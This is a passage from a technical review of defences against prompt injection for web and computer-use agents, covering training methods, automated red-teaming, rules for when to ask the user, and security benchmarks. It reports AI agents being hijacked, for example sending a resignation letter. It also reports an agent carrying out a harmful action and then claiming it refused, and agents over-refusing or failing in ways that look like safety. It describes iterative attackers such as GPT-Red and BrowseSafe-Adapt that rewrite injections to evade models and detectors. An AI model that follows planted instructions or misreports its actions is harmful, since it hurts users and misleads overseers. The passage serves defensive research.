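| SecAlign with injections in varied positions | 15.5% | 0% | 48.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign (both changes) | 84.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% |

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against the model trained with SecAlign, but the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. This happened because SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, a version trained this way returned an empty answer.

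Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also replaces the training answers, written by an old OpenAI model, with answers from the model to be trained, so that model doesn't have to imitate another model's style while learning to ignore injections. Training on answers from GPT-5 worked less well, with 57.7% benign task success on AgentDojo and 7.7% attack success.

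The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred because the original Llama model often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating one, and the security training happened to fix this. It is more realistic to expect a small loss in benign task success. When Chen and colleagues trained three other models, benign task success on AgentDojo fell by 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points. For Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

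An agent also has to work with harmless text that looks like instructions. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, Llama did so correctly 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% afterwards.

Rephrasing a command is easier than deciding whether to follow it, though. The printer's support page might include an instruction to remove the old driver first, which a good agent should take into account. Meta-SecAlign treats every instruction in the data as something to ignore, and Chen and colleagues accept that it offers no protection when an agent has to choose which instructions to follow, as browsing agents constantly do.

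The training attacks also never change, so an attacker can study the finished model and search for wording that still works. One such search, guided by the model's internal calculations, succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on a test of instruction-following, compared with 98.1% against the model without this training.

### Training against an attacker that learns

In adversarial training, an automated attacker searches for the agent's weaknesses, and the developer retrains the agent on the attacks that work.

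OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for its browser agent:

1. The attacker, a language model, receives a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email. It writes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent on the injection and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.
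4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on its successes and failures, so it gets better at finding attacks.
5. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the planted instructions and keep to the user's task, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.

In one attack found this way, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply.

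The attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it should help OpenAI find weaknesses before criminals do. The company released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025, but its announcement gave no before-and-after figures for attacks or ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became or whether the agent became over-cautious.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system that OpenAI built later. The system trains one attacker against several defending models simultaneously. The attacker is rewarded when a valid attack succeeds. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they can't do well just by stopping.

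This works only if the task is still possible after the attack. If an attacker could delete the facts the agent needs, no defender could earn the reward for completing the task. The rules therefore limit what the attacker can change. In browsing exercises, it can edit the text of one website. In exercises based on screenshots, it can change a fixed area, such as an advertisement or a comment. When it replaces an image in a search result, it must keep the facts needed for the user's task.

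Training against several defenders kept the attacker from settling on a narrow range of attacks, as it had in early experiments with a single defender. In a smaller experiment on direct attacks in chats, Wallace and colleagues also found that defenders became more resistant when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed, even if the fixed attacker could revise its attempts.

Early in training, the attacks told the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the model's own reasoning, which exploits the confusion between roles that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell had measured. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the later attacks, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

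To check that GPT-5.6 hadn't just memorised its training attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on categories of task they had left out of this training. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks but left substantial gaps.

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more or doing less. OpenAI says it tested for this and found normal capabilities unaffected. The announcement gives no figures for those tests, so outsiders can't judge whether GPT-5.6 avoids more harmless pages than earlier models.

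### Training on ordinary tasks as well as attacks

Academic researchers have built similar systems. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) treats training as a game between an attacker and an agent. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also generates new tasks for the agent, and reports improvements in both the agent's resistance to attacks and its general performance.

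Developers can also discourage unnecessary refusals by balancing the training examples. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains chat models to refuse harmful requests, uses equal numbers of harmful and ordinary requests, so a model that refused everything would do badly on half of them.

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) measured how training changed a web agent's success with and without attacks. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to fill in forms. The agent practised in a simulator, a language model that predicts what a page will look like after each action. Another model checked whether the agent had completed the task.

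The first stage of training had no attacks. A task-writing model received the highest reward for tasks that the agent completed about half the time. In this type of training, the agent learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from tasks that it always or never completes.

In the second stage, an attacker could add one misleading notice to a page. The researchers recorded the agent completing a task, then replayed the run with the notice added. The attacker earned a reward only if the agent now failed the task it had completed before. This kept the attacker from getting credit for tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

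The agent trained on a mixture of new attacks, old attacks and tasks with no attack. It earned 1 for completing a task and −1 for failing. If the attacker had named a target action, the agent earned 0 instead of −1 when it failed without taking that action.

An agent should take far more risk under this reward than under DUDE's. Suppose continuing will lead either to success or to the attacker's chosen action, and stopping scores 0. The agent should then continue whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If the attacker hasn't named an action, stopping gets the same score as any other failure, so the agent has no reason to stop.

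The researchers tested the agent on 150 tasks, three times each in most cases. They used attackers from the training process and Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that had taken no part in it:

| Stage of training | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, attackers from training | Tasks completed, Kimi-K3 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After practice on ordinary tasks | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not reported |
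| After one round with attacks | 77.33% | 53.70% | 29.67% |
| After three rounds with attacks | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

By the end of training, the agent was better at ordinary tasks and more likely to finish tasks under attack. The first round of attacks had made it slightly worse at both, although the drop under attack was small enough to be chance. A developer who stopped after that round might have concluded that safety and usefulness conflict.

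About two thirds of the agent's improvement against the attackers came from the first stage of training, before it had seen any attacks. The three rounds with attacks added only 3.14 percentage points. Getting better at filling in forms evidently helped the agent finish despite distractions.

Practising first on ordinary tasks mattered more for benign task success than for completion under attack. When Hashmi and colleagues skipped that stage, benign task success fell below its starting point to 71.56% after one round of training with attacks, then recovered to 76.67% after three. Completion under attack ended at 57.04%, almost the same as with the full training.

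These results come from a simulator that can make mistakes, such as showing a form value that the agent never entered. The researchers also ran the same tasks without attacks in a real browser, using software to check the submitted forms. The untrained agent completed 25.56% of the tasks there, and the agent that had practiced on ordinary tasks completed 44.44%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the simulator. The researchers didn't test the final, attack-trained agent in a real browser.

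Counting completed tasks has an advantage over counting successful attacks, because an agent gets no credit for avoiding an attack by doing nothing. But this measure can count a sensible refusal as a failure. When the simulator added the attacker's notice, it sometimes removed a button the agent needed, and the researchers didn't check whether each task was still possible. In those cases, the agent's best option was to stop and tell the user.

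## When to open a page, skip it or ask the user

Asking the user gives an agent one more chance to avoid a trap that its scanner and training have missed, but it also interrupts someone who delegated the task so that they would not have to do it. An agent therefore needs a way to decide when to ask.

### A rule for asking

The decision depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that opening the page causes harm.
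- **L** is the loss if it does.
- **d** is the share of bad pages that the user would catch if asked.
- **C** is the cost of interrupting the user.

Opening the page without asking costs p × L on average. Asking costs C, and the user still approves some bad pages, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. If the user approves every good page, asking is cheaper when:

p × d × L > C

The left side is the average loss that the question prevents.

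Suppose one page in 1,000 causes harm (p = 0.001), the user would catch half of the bad ones if asked (d = 0.5), and a question costs $0.10. An agent comparing printer prices while logged out risks $5. Asking would prevent an average loss of a quarter of a cent, so the agent should open the page without asking. An agent that opens an outside guide to transfer fees while signed in to the user's bank account risks $5,000. Asking would prevent an average loss of $2.50, so this agent should ask. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss is more than $200.

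The rule also gives the highest risk an agent should accept without asking, C / (d × L). This is 4% for the logged-out agent and 0.004% for the agent logged in to the bank account, whereas DUDE's reward implied a threshold of about 15% regardless of the stakes.

Ten cents is a plausible cost for asking the user a short question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant, taking about eight seconds per action. Eight seconds is worth 10 cents at $45 an hour. This estimate doesn't include the effect of losing one's train of thought.

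### Using another source instead

An agent can often skip a doubtful page because another site has the same information. Let q be the chance that the other source causes harm, and S the cost of finding and reading it. Skipping then costs S + q × L. If S is $0.01 and q is 0.0001 (also invented), the average costs are:

| Situation | Open | Ask | Use another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out, $5 at risk | $0.005 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
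| In a bank account, $5,000 at risk | $5.00 | $2.60 | $0.51 |

The agent with access to the bank account should skip the page and read a different guide. Skipping is better than opening the page when (p − q) × L is greater than S, and better than asking the user when S + q × L is less than C + p × (1 − d) × L. If looking elsewhere is less of a burden than asking (S < C), skipping is better than asking whenever the other source is safer than the original page would be after the user checked it.

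Replacing a risky page with another source only helps if the other source is safer and as useful. If it is equally risky, the agent has spent a cent without reducing the risk. This can happen when an attacker has planted several pages in the search results, because both sources may belong to the attacker. The printer manufacturer's site may also be the only good place to get the driver, and an agent that skips it would then fail the task.

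OpenAI's link check already includes this option, since it can send the agent to another website instead of warning the user.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that a safer route often exists. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. No comparable figures exist for web pages.

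### Why the rule is hard to apply

Nobody knows p accurately. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one in 124,000 of the addresses they scanned. At that rate, asking the user would prevent an average loss of only two cents, even if every injection worked, so the agent with access to the bank account should open the page without asking. If the rate were one in 1,000, the agent should ask first.

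The risk also depends on the agent's model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against the latest Claude models. If one page in 1,000 is hostile, asking the user in the bank example prevents an average loss of 48 cents at the first rate and a fifth of a cent at the second. The rates are uncertain because Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who practised against the current Claude models might do much better.

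Attackers can also choose pages that look safe. An agent that estimates p from a site's reputation will assign a low risk to the printer manufacturer's forum and open a page with a hostile comment there without asking. Asking the user might not help either, because the user trusts the manufacturer. The stakes are harder for an attacker to disguise, since they depend on which accounts the agent can use and what it can do with them. This is a good reason to decide when to ask mainly based on L.

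Finally, d falls as warnings multiply. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding exercise in which Claude Code asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. With p at 0.001 and C at $0.10, these rates change the break-even loss considerably:

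| Share of bad pages the user catches | Loss above which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% (invented) | $200 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $588 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $735 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | $2,000 |

The catch rate for web pages could be higher, because the testers were reading commands rather than warnings about websites and had none of their own work at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop in the catch rate is a difference between groups of people and may not be entirely due to fatigue.

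If fatigue is the cause, every question makes the later ones less useful. A fall of 12 percentage points over 50 requests is about 0.24 points per request. In the bank example, asking one question would make each later one worth 1.2 cents less. With 20 more questions to come, the total loss would be 24 cents, which is more than the interruption itself costs.

### What agents ask about now

Current products differ in what prompts a question:

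| Agent | How it handles an ordinary new page | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT loading a link | Opens the page if its exact address is in the public index | When the address isn't in the index and the agent doesn't try another site |
| Chrome's auto browse | Uses a model to check that the site is relevant | At the start, before sensitive sites and before consequential actions |
| Claude in Chrome, Manual | Needs the user's approval of an action or a plan | Throughout the task |
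| Claude in Chrome, Auto | Checks each action automatically | When it can't find a safe way to continue, and before certain sensitive actions |
| Codex with Auto-review | Sends a request to visit a new domain to the AI reviewer | When it can't find a safe alternative to a refused action |

OpenAI's warning, titled "Check this link is safe", displays the address and lets the user copy or open it. A careful user could notice their own email address in the query, but probably not a password that an attacker had encoded as random-looking text.

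Whether Chrome asks the user depends more on the stakes. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan before the agent starts. The agent is supposed to ask again before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data. It may hand control to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Parker says Chrome recognises the sensitive sites from a fixed list, so looking harmless doesn't exempt a page. However, the agent could open an ordinary forum page with a hostile comment on it without asking, and the user wouldn't get a question until the agent tried to do something consequential.

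Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, the older side panel asks the user to approve a plan listing the websites Claude will use. The newer panel, part of Anthropic's Cowork agent, instead asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that site, or deny it. Auto mode is the default in the newer panel. Skip mode turns off both the routine questions and the automatic check.

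Claude asks before downloading a file even on a site where the user has chosen to allow everything, so it would still ask during the printer task. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that Claude asks before opening financial sites. The permissions guide requires the user's approval before Claude enters sensitive data, but the safety page prohibits Claude from entering it, so a user can't tell whether Claude will ask or refuse.

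ChatGPT's agent gives users less control over when it asks. OpenAI says the agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" for certain sites. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which tested five commercial agents in May and June, found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent uses. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval to do so.

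### How people answer

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in everyday use, up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's AI reviewer also approved about 99% of the actions it examined. The planted dangerous command is much better evidence that people often approve without reading.

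Many users also choose not to be asked for permission. In Claude Code, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

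People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones. In a second group, an AI reviewer approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unauthorised ones, to the user. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions. Asking fewer questions therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, but it didn't reduce protection much either.

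Yan's participants may have caught far more than the testers reading commands because they read plain descriptions and had nothing else to do. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked for but may have welcomed. Only 20.6% of those who reviewed every action let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

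The people who reviewed everything also blocked 5.9% of the necessary actions, so the assumption in the rule that users approve every good page is too optimistic. If a wrongly rejected page costs $1 in lost work, that rejection rate adds about six cents to the cost of each question.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unauthorised actions. Yan filled part of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. It still suggests that settings alone won't protect users who choose "ask" and then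 approve the action.

### Predicting the user's answer

An agent could ask the user less often if it could predict the answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 205 people. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools. Their options were always, just this once, not this time and never.

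The prediction system gave a language model the user's earlier decisions, some personal details and recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%. But those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were approvals, so software that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The system scored only 66.9% with no record of a user's earlier decisions, and 77.7% with examples from one to four earlier tasks. The test also left out every "just this once" and "not this time" answer, the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again.

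Wrongly granting a request can do much more harm than wrongly refusing one. The system granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, and one such mistake could expose a passport number. A wrong refusal might only lead to another question.

Even a perfect prediction can be unsafe, because people often share too much. When participants thought unnecessary data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on their answers would learn to do the same, and a hostile page could exploit this by making its request look necessary. These predictions are better suited to matters of taste, such as whether to share a music history, than to deciding whether a page is safe.

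### The case for fewer questions

Anthropic's experiment provides the strongest evidence for replacing most questions with an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked only 13.6%. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer made Codex stop for approval about 200 times less often. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the agents they tested and benefit if those agents can work longer without supervision, but small choices in study design are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one Anthropic found.

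An automatic check also changes the result of the rule. If it catches 89% of bad pages, as it did with commands, p in the bank example falls from 0.001 to 0.00011. If users catch 17% of the rest, asking about every remaining page prevents an average loss of about nine cents per question, slightly less than the question costs. Asking before the agent transfers money would still be worthwhile, because more is at stake and there are far fewer transfers than pages.

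People may also pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read plans before answering. A browsing agent could therefore ask the user to approve a list of sites and actions at the start, then ask again only before a payment, a login or a message. It shouldn't ask each time its page scanner raises an alarm, since most of those alarms are false.

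*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission designs using simulated users, and none was best for every task. User input improved privacy and security, and AI help with decisions could reduce the user's effort.

### Errors that nobody sees

The main objection to automatic approval is that users can't see its mistakes. Anthropic's earlier tests included 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. The automatic check missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. Anthropic concedes that people who review every action carefully might be worse off with the automatic check.

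Users may not know that software is answering for them. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and asked for an email draft. Claude created the draft without asking, and a technical record showed that the software had marked approval as unnecessary. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be asked every time. Feeling in control is also not a reliable sign of safety. Yan's participants reported similarly high control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the fewest unauthorised actions.

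Automatic checks can also fail for many people at once. If each user has a 13.6% chance of catching an attack, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 20 users will catch it and be able to report it. But a hostile page that gets past an automatic check may get past it for all 20. An attacker can also practise against the check in private.

A record of what the agent did would make these mistakes easier to find. Chrome marks the sites Gemini visited in the user's browsing history, and a product could also list every risky action its software approved. The user could then delete an unwanted draft or cancel an order before it shipped. The list would come too late for a leaked password or a completed bank transfer, so the agent still needs to ask before doing anything that risks either, even if many users will answer badly.

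## Measuring safety and usefulness together

A test that counts only successful attacks would give a perfect score to a browsing agent that refuses to open any page. Such an agent can't be hijacked, but it also can't do useful tasks such as finding a printer driver.

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, found a milder version of this problem. They gave a GPT-4o-mini agent 84 tasks, each with a prompt injection. In one setup, no attacker reached their goal, but the agent completed only 25 of the users' tasks (30%). In another, two attackers succeeded and the agent completed 63 (75%).

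The injections diverted the agent in 45 of the 84 runs, and it got a perfect score only because it then failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence".

### How much a successful trap has to cost

Suppose agent A completes 90% of its tasks and falls for 10% of the traps it meets, while agent B completes 60% and falls for 1%. If one task in 1,000 contains a trap, then 100,000 tasks contain 100 traps:

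| Agent | Tasks completed | Traps that work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 10 |
| B | 60,000 | 1 |

Choosing B means giving up 30,000 completed tasks to prevent nine successful traps, or about 3,300 tasks per trap. B is the better agent only if preventing one successful trap is worth more than completing those 3,300 tasks. If one task in ten contains a trap, B still completes 30,000 fewer tasks but prevents 900 successful traps, so the break-even point falls to about 33 tasks per trap.

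The general formula is:

break-even cost = (u_A − u_B) / (r × (f_A − f_B))

Here u is the share of tasks an agent completes, f is the share of traps it falls for, and r is the share of tasks that contain a trap. The result is measured in completed tasks. If a completed task is worth $2 to the user and one task in 1,000 contains a trap, B is worth choosing only when the average successful trap costs more than about $6,700. An unwanted warranty would cost far less than that, but an emptied bank account might cost that much. A developer could reasonably use A for comparing printer prices and B for anything that involves the user's bank.

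The least certain number is r. Khodayari and colleagues found a rate of about one page in 124,000. At that rate, one ten-page task in 12,400 would contain a trap, and B would be better only if the harm from a trap outweighed the value of about 41,000 completed tasks. But that rate leaves out disguised injections and ordinary scams, so the true r could be much higher. Researchers should therefore report u and f separately, so developers can supply their own estimates of r and of the harm.

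### What five security tests measure

Researchers have built several large tests of agent security, and these five differ in what they present and score:

| Test | Size | Where the attack is | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | 84 tasks | Posts and comments on two websites | Whether the agent is diverted, whether the attacker succeeds, whether the user's task gets done |
| VPI-Bench | 306 cases | Pop-ups, chat messages and emails | Whether the agent attempts the attack, whether it completes it |
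| RedTeamCUA | 864 examples | Forum posts, chat messages and shared files | Whether the agent attempts the attack, whether it completes it |
| OS-Harm | 150 tasks | Varies, and some tasks have no outside attacker | Safety and task completion |
| DTap | 6,682 tasks, including 3,876 attacks | Simulated apps, the agent's tools and the user's own requests | Whether the attacker succeeds, and task completion on harmless tasks |

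*WASP* uses working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. Attackers can post only where a stranger could, but they have serious goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on an account. The users' tasks are deliberately easy. One GPT-4o agent completed 82% of them under attack, but only 19% of a harder set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites. A good usefulness score on *WASP* is therefore weak evidence that an agent is useful.

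*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, with malicious instructions visible on the page. Three language models vote on whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it. The two main scores don't measure whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that did nothing would score very well.

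In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that control a whole computer as well as a browser. They paired nine user tasks, such as installing software, with 24 attacker goals and made four versions of each pair. The attacker guesses what the user wants and mixes harmful steps into genuine instructions, much like a hostile comment in the printer forum.

The 150 tasks in *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. A single overall score would therefore be a poor guide to how safely an agent browses.

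In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated environments, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Their software checks the final state of each environment, such as whether a payment went through. This check matters because some agents carried out a harmful action and then said they wouldn't do it, which a judge who read only the final message would have recorded as a refusal.

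### Where the agent starts

Most of these tests don't measure how well an agent avoids hostile pages, because the agent has no way to avoid them. *WASP* sends the agent directly to the page with the injection. In *VPI-Bench*, either the user's request contains the link or the software opens the page before the task begins.

*RedTeamCUA* has two settings. One starts the agent at the injection, because Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often got lost on the way, and failing to reach an attack doesn't show that an agent can resist it. In the other, the agent has to find its own way from the start of the task. The task still leads to the injection, so a careful agent can't avoid it by choosing a different source. Agents in DTap also navigate freely, but the attacks are in the messages, files and tools they need for their work.

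None of the five tests was built to offer an agent several competing sources and record which ones it opens. *SAFESEARCH* comes closer, since it plants an unreliable page among real search results, but it scores the agent's answer, not its choice of links. An agent that chooses links very well would therefore get little credit for it on any of the tests.

Starting a test at the hostile page is still a sensible way to study what the agent does next. It also shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on the user's task. When Cao and colleagues asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to emails, it attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases, compared with 16.67% when they asked it to summarise emails. The difference probably arose because sending a message fits naturally with replying.

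### Old scores and newer ones

The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the three models below. In *WASP*, the injections diverted an agent running on OpenAI's o1 in 85.7% of tasks, but the attacker succeeded in only 16.7%. In the *RedTeamCUA* tests that start at the injection, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator.

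These scores also depend heavily on the test, so scores from different tests can't be compared, even for the same model. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 13% of tasks, the lowest rate of six models. On the Amazon pages in *VPI-Bench*, a GPT-5 agent completed the attacker's task 96.5% of the time.

Attacks still often succeeded against newer agents. In a later version of *RedTeamCUA*, they succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6 when the agents had to navigate on their own. In DTap, about a quarter of attacks succeeded against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. Attacks planted by outsiders succeeded most often against agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, at 55.7%. But the DTap totals include attacks hidden in the agent's own tools and add-ons, which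 worked better than attacks in the content it read, so the rate for hostile pages alone would probably be lower.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a test's attacks are out of date. *SIR* (Xiong, He and colleagues) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 *RedTeamCUA* tasks. The hand-written attacks never worked, but an automated attacker succeeded in 8% of tasks without feedback and in 28% after three rounds of learning from its failures.

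### BrowseSafe-Adapt

*BrowseSafe++*, which introduced the paired pages for training injection detectors, also describes a much more persistent attacker called BrowseSafe-Adapt. It starts with an injection from the dataset and works as follows:

1. The software puts the injection on a page and runs the agent on the user's task in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files, messages and tools the agent needs.
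2. A checker compares the agent's answer and the state of the sandbox with a goal set in advance.
3. If the attack has failed, one model works out why and another rewrites the injection. It can change the wording, format or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.
4. The software resets the sandbox and tries again, up to 64 attempts in total. To avoid getting stuck, the attacker keeps a record of different strategies and sometimes returns to an earlier one.

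The researchers ran this attacker on 1,024 tasks against agents running on seven models. Some attacks aimed to change the agent's answer, for instance by adding a false claim. Others aimed to change the state of an application, such as by sending a message. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attacker succeeded:

| Model | Original attack | Revised, changed answer | Revised, changed state | Revised, all tasks |
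|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The original attacks gave a misleading safety ranking. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe as Claude Sonnet 5 against them, but the revised attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as against Claude Sonnet 5.

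Whether an attack changes the agent's answer or makes it take an action matters more to users than the overall attack success rate. A user can check a suspicious answer against another source but can't undo a sent email. Claude Sonnet 5 often gave an answer the attacker wanted, but it rarely took an action for the attacker. The five weakest models were much less resistant to both kinds of attack.

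Some of the increase could come from repetition alone, because an attack counts as successful if any one of the 64 attempts works. If every attempt had GPT-5.5's original success rate of 0.49%, at least one of 64 would work about 27% of the time. The actual figure was 65.23%, so the revisions probably helped. The same calculation gives 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, well above its actual 30.66%, so its result doesn't show whether the revisions helped. Running each successful attack several more times would settle the question.

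These rates apply to an attacker who can rehearse against the same agent, on the same page, with the same task. Someone who plants a comment in a printer forum doesn't know what each visitor will ask their agent to do. But criminals can buy access to the same models and practise on likely tasks, so they aren't limited to a single attempt. The seven models tested didn't include stronger ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers used only in other experiments.

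### What a scanner is worth against this attacker

The researchers repeated the test on the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent, with their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, screening each page. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. It was much less effective against revised injections, because the attacker learned to write ones that the detector didn't flag. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed.

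The detector's false alarms also cost the agent 6.64 percentage points of benign task success. With these figures, the break-even formula shows how much a successful attack must cost before the detector is worth having. The last column assumes that one task in 1,000 contains an attack:

| Attacker | Success without detector | Success with detector | Break-even cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
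| Uses the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% | About 2,500 |
| Makes up to 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% | About 360 |
| Makes up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% | About 710 |

The detector blocks nearly all of the original injections, but it helps least against them because the agent would have resisted most of them anyway. The benefit is largest against a moderately persistent attacker. Measuring only the share of hostile pages blocked would not have shown this difference.

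An agent that could switch to another source would lose fewer than 6.64 points, so the detector would be worth using even if each attack did less harm.

The experiment also shows why completing the user's task isn't evidence of safety. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed an application's state, the protected agent also did what the user had asked, so the user would have had no obvious reason to look for anything else.

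### Defences against ordinary-looking pop-ups

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested a less obvious kind of attack in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their pop-ups look like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again or to confirm that the visitor is human. The button leads to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a malicious download. The destination appears only in the page's code, so a defence that examines a screenshot can't detect it.

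One study combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm to make 180 pages for each of two types of agent. One type sees only the screen, and the other also receives a list of the page's clickable elements. For each attack, the study recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action.

Recording each stage of an attack helps to show whether a defence caused it to fail. With no defence, the agent with the element list always reached the attacker's page, but in 15.3% of those runs it did nothing there. A researcher who looked only at the final stage could easily credit a defence for similar failures in defended runs.

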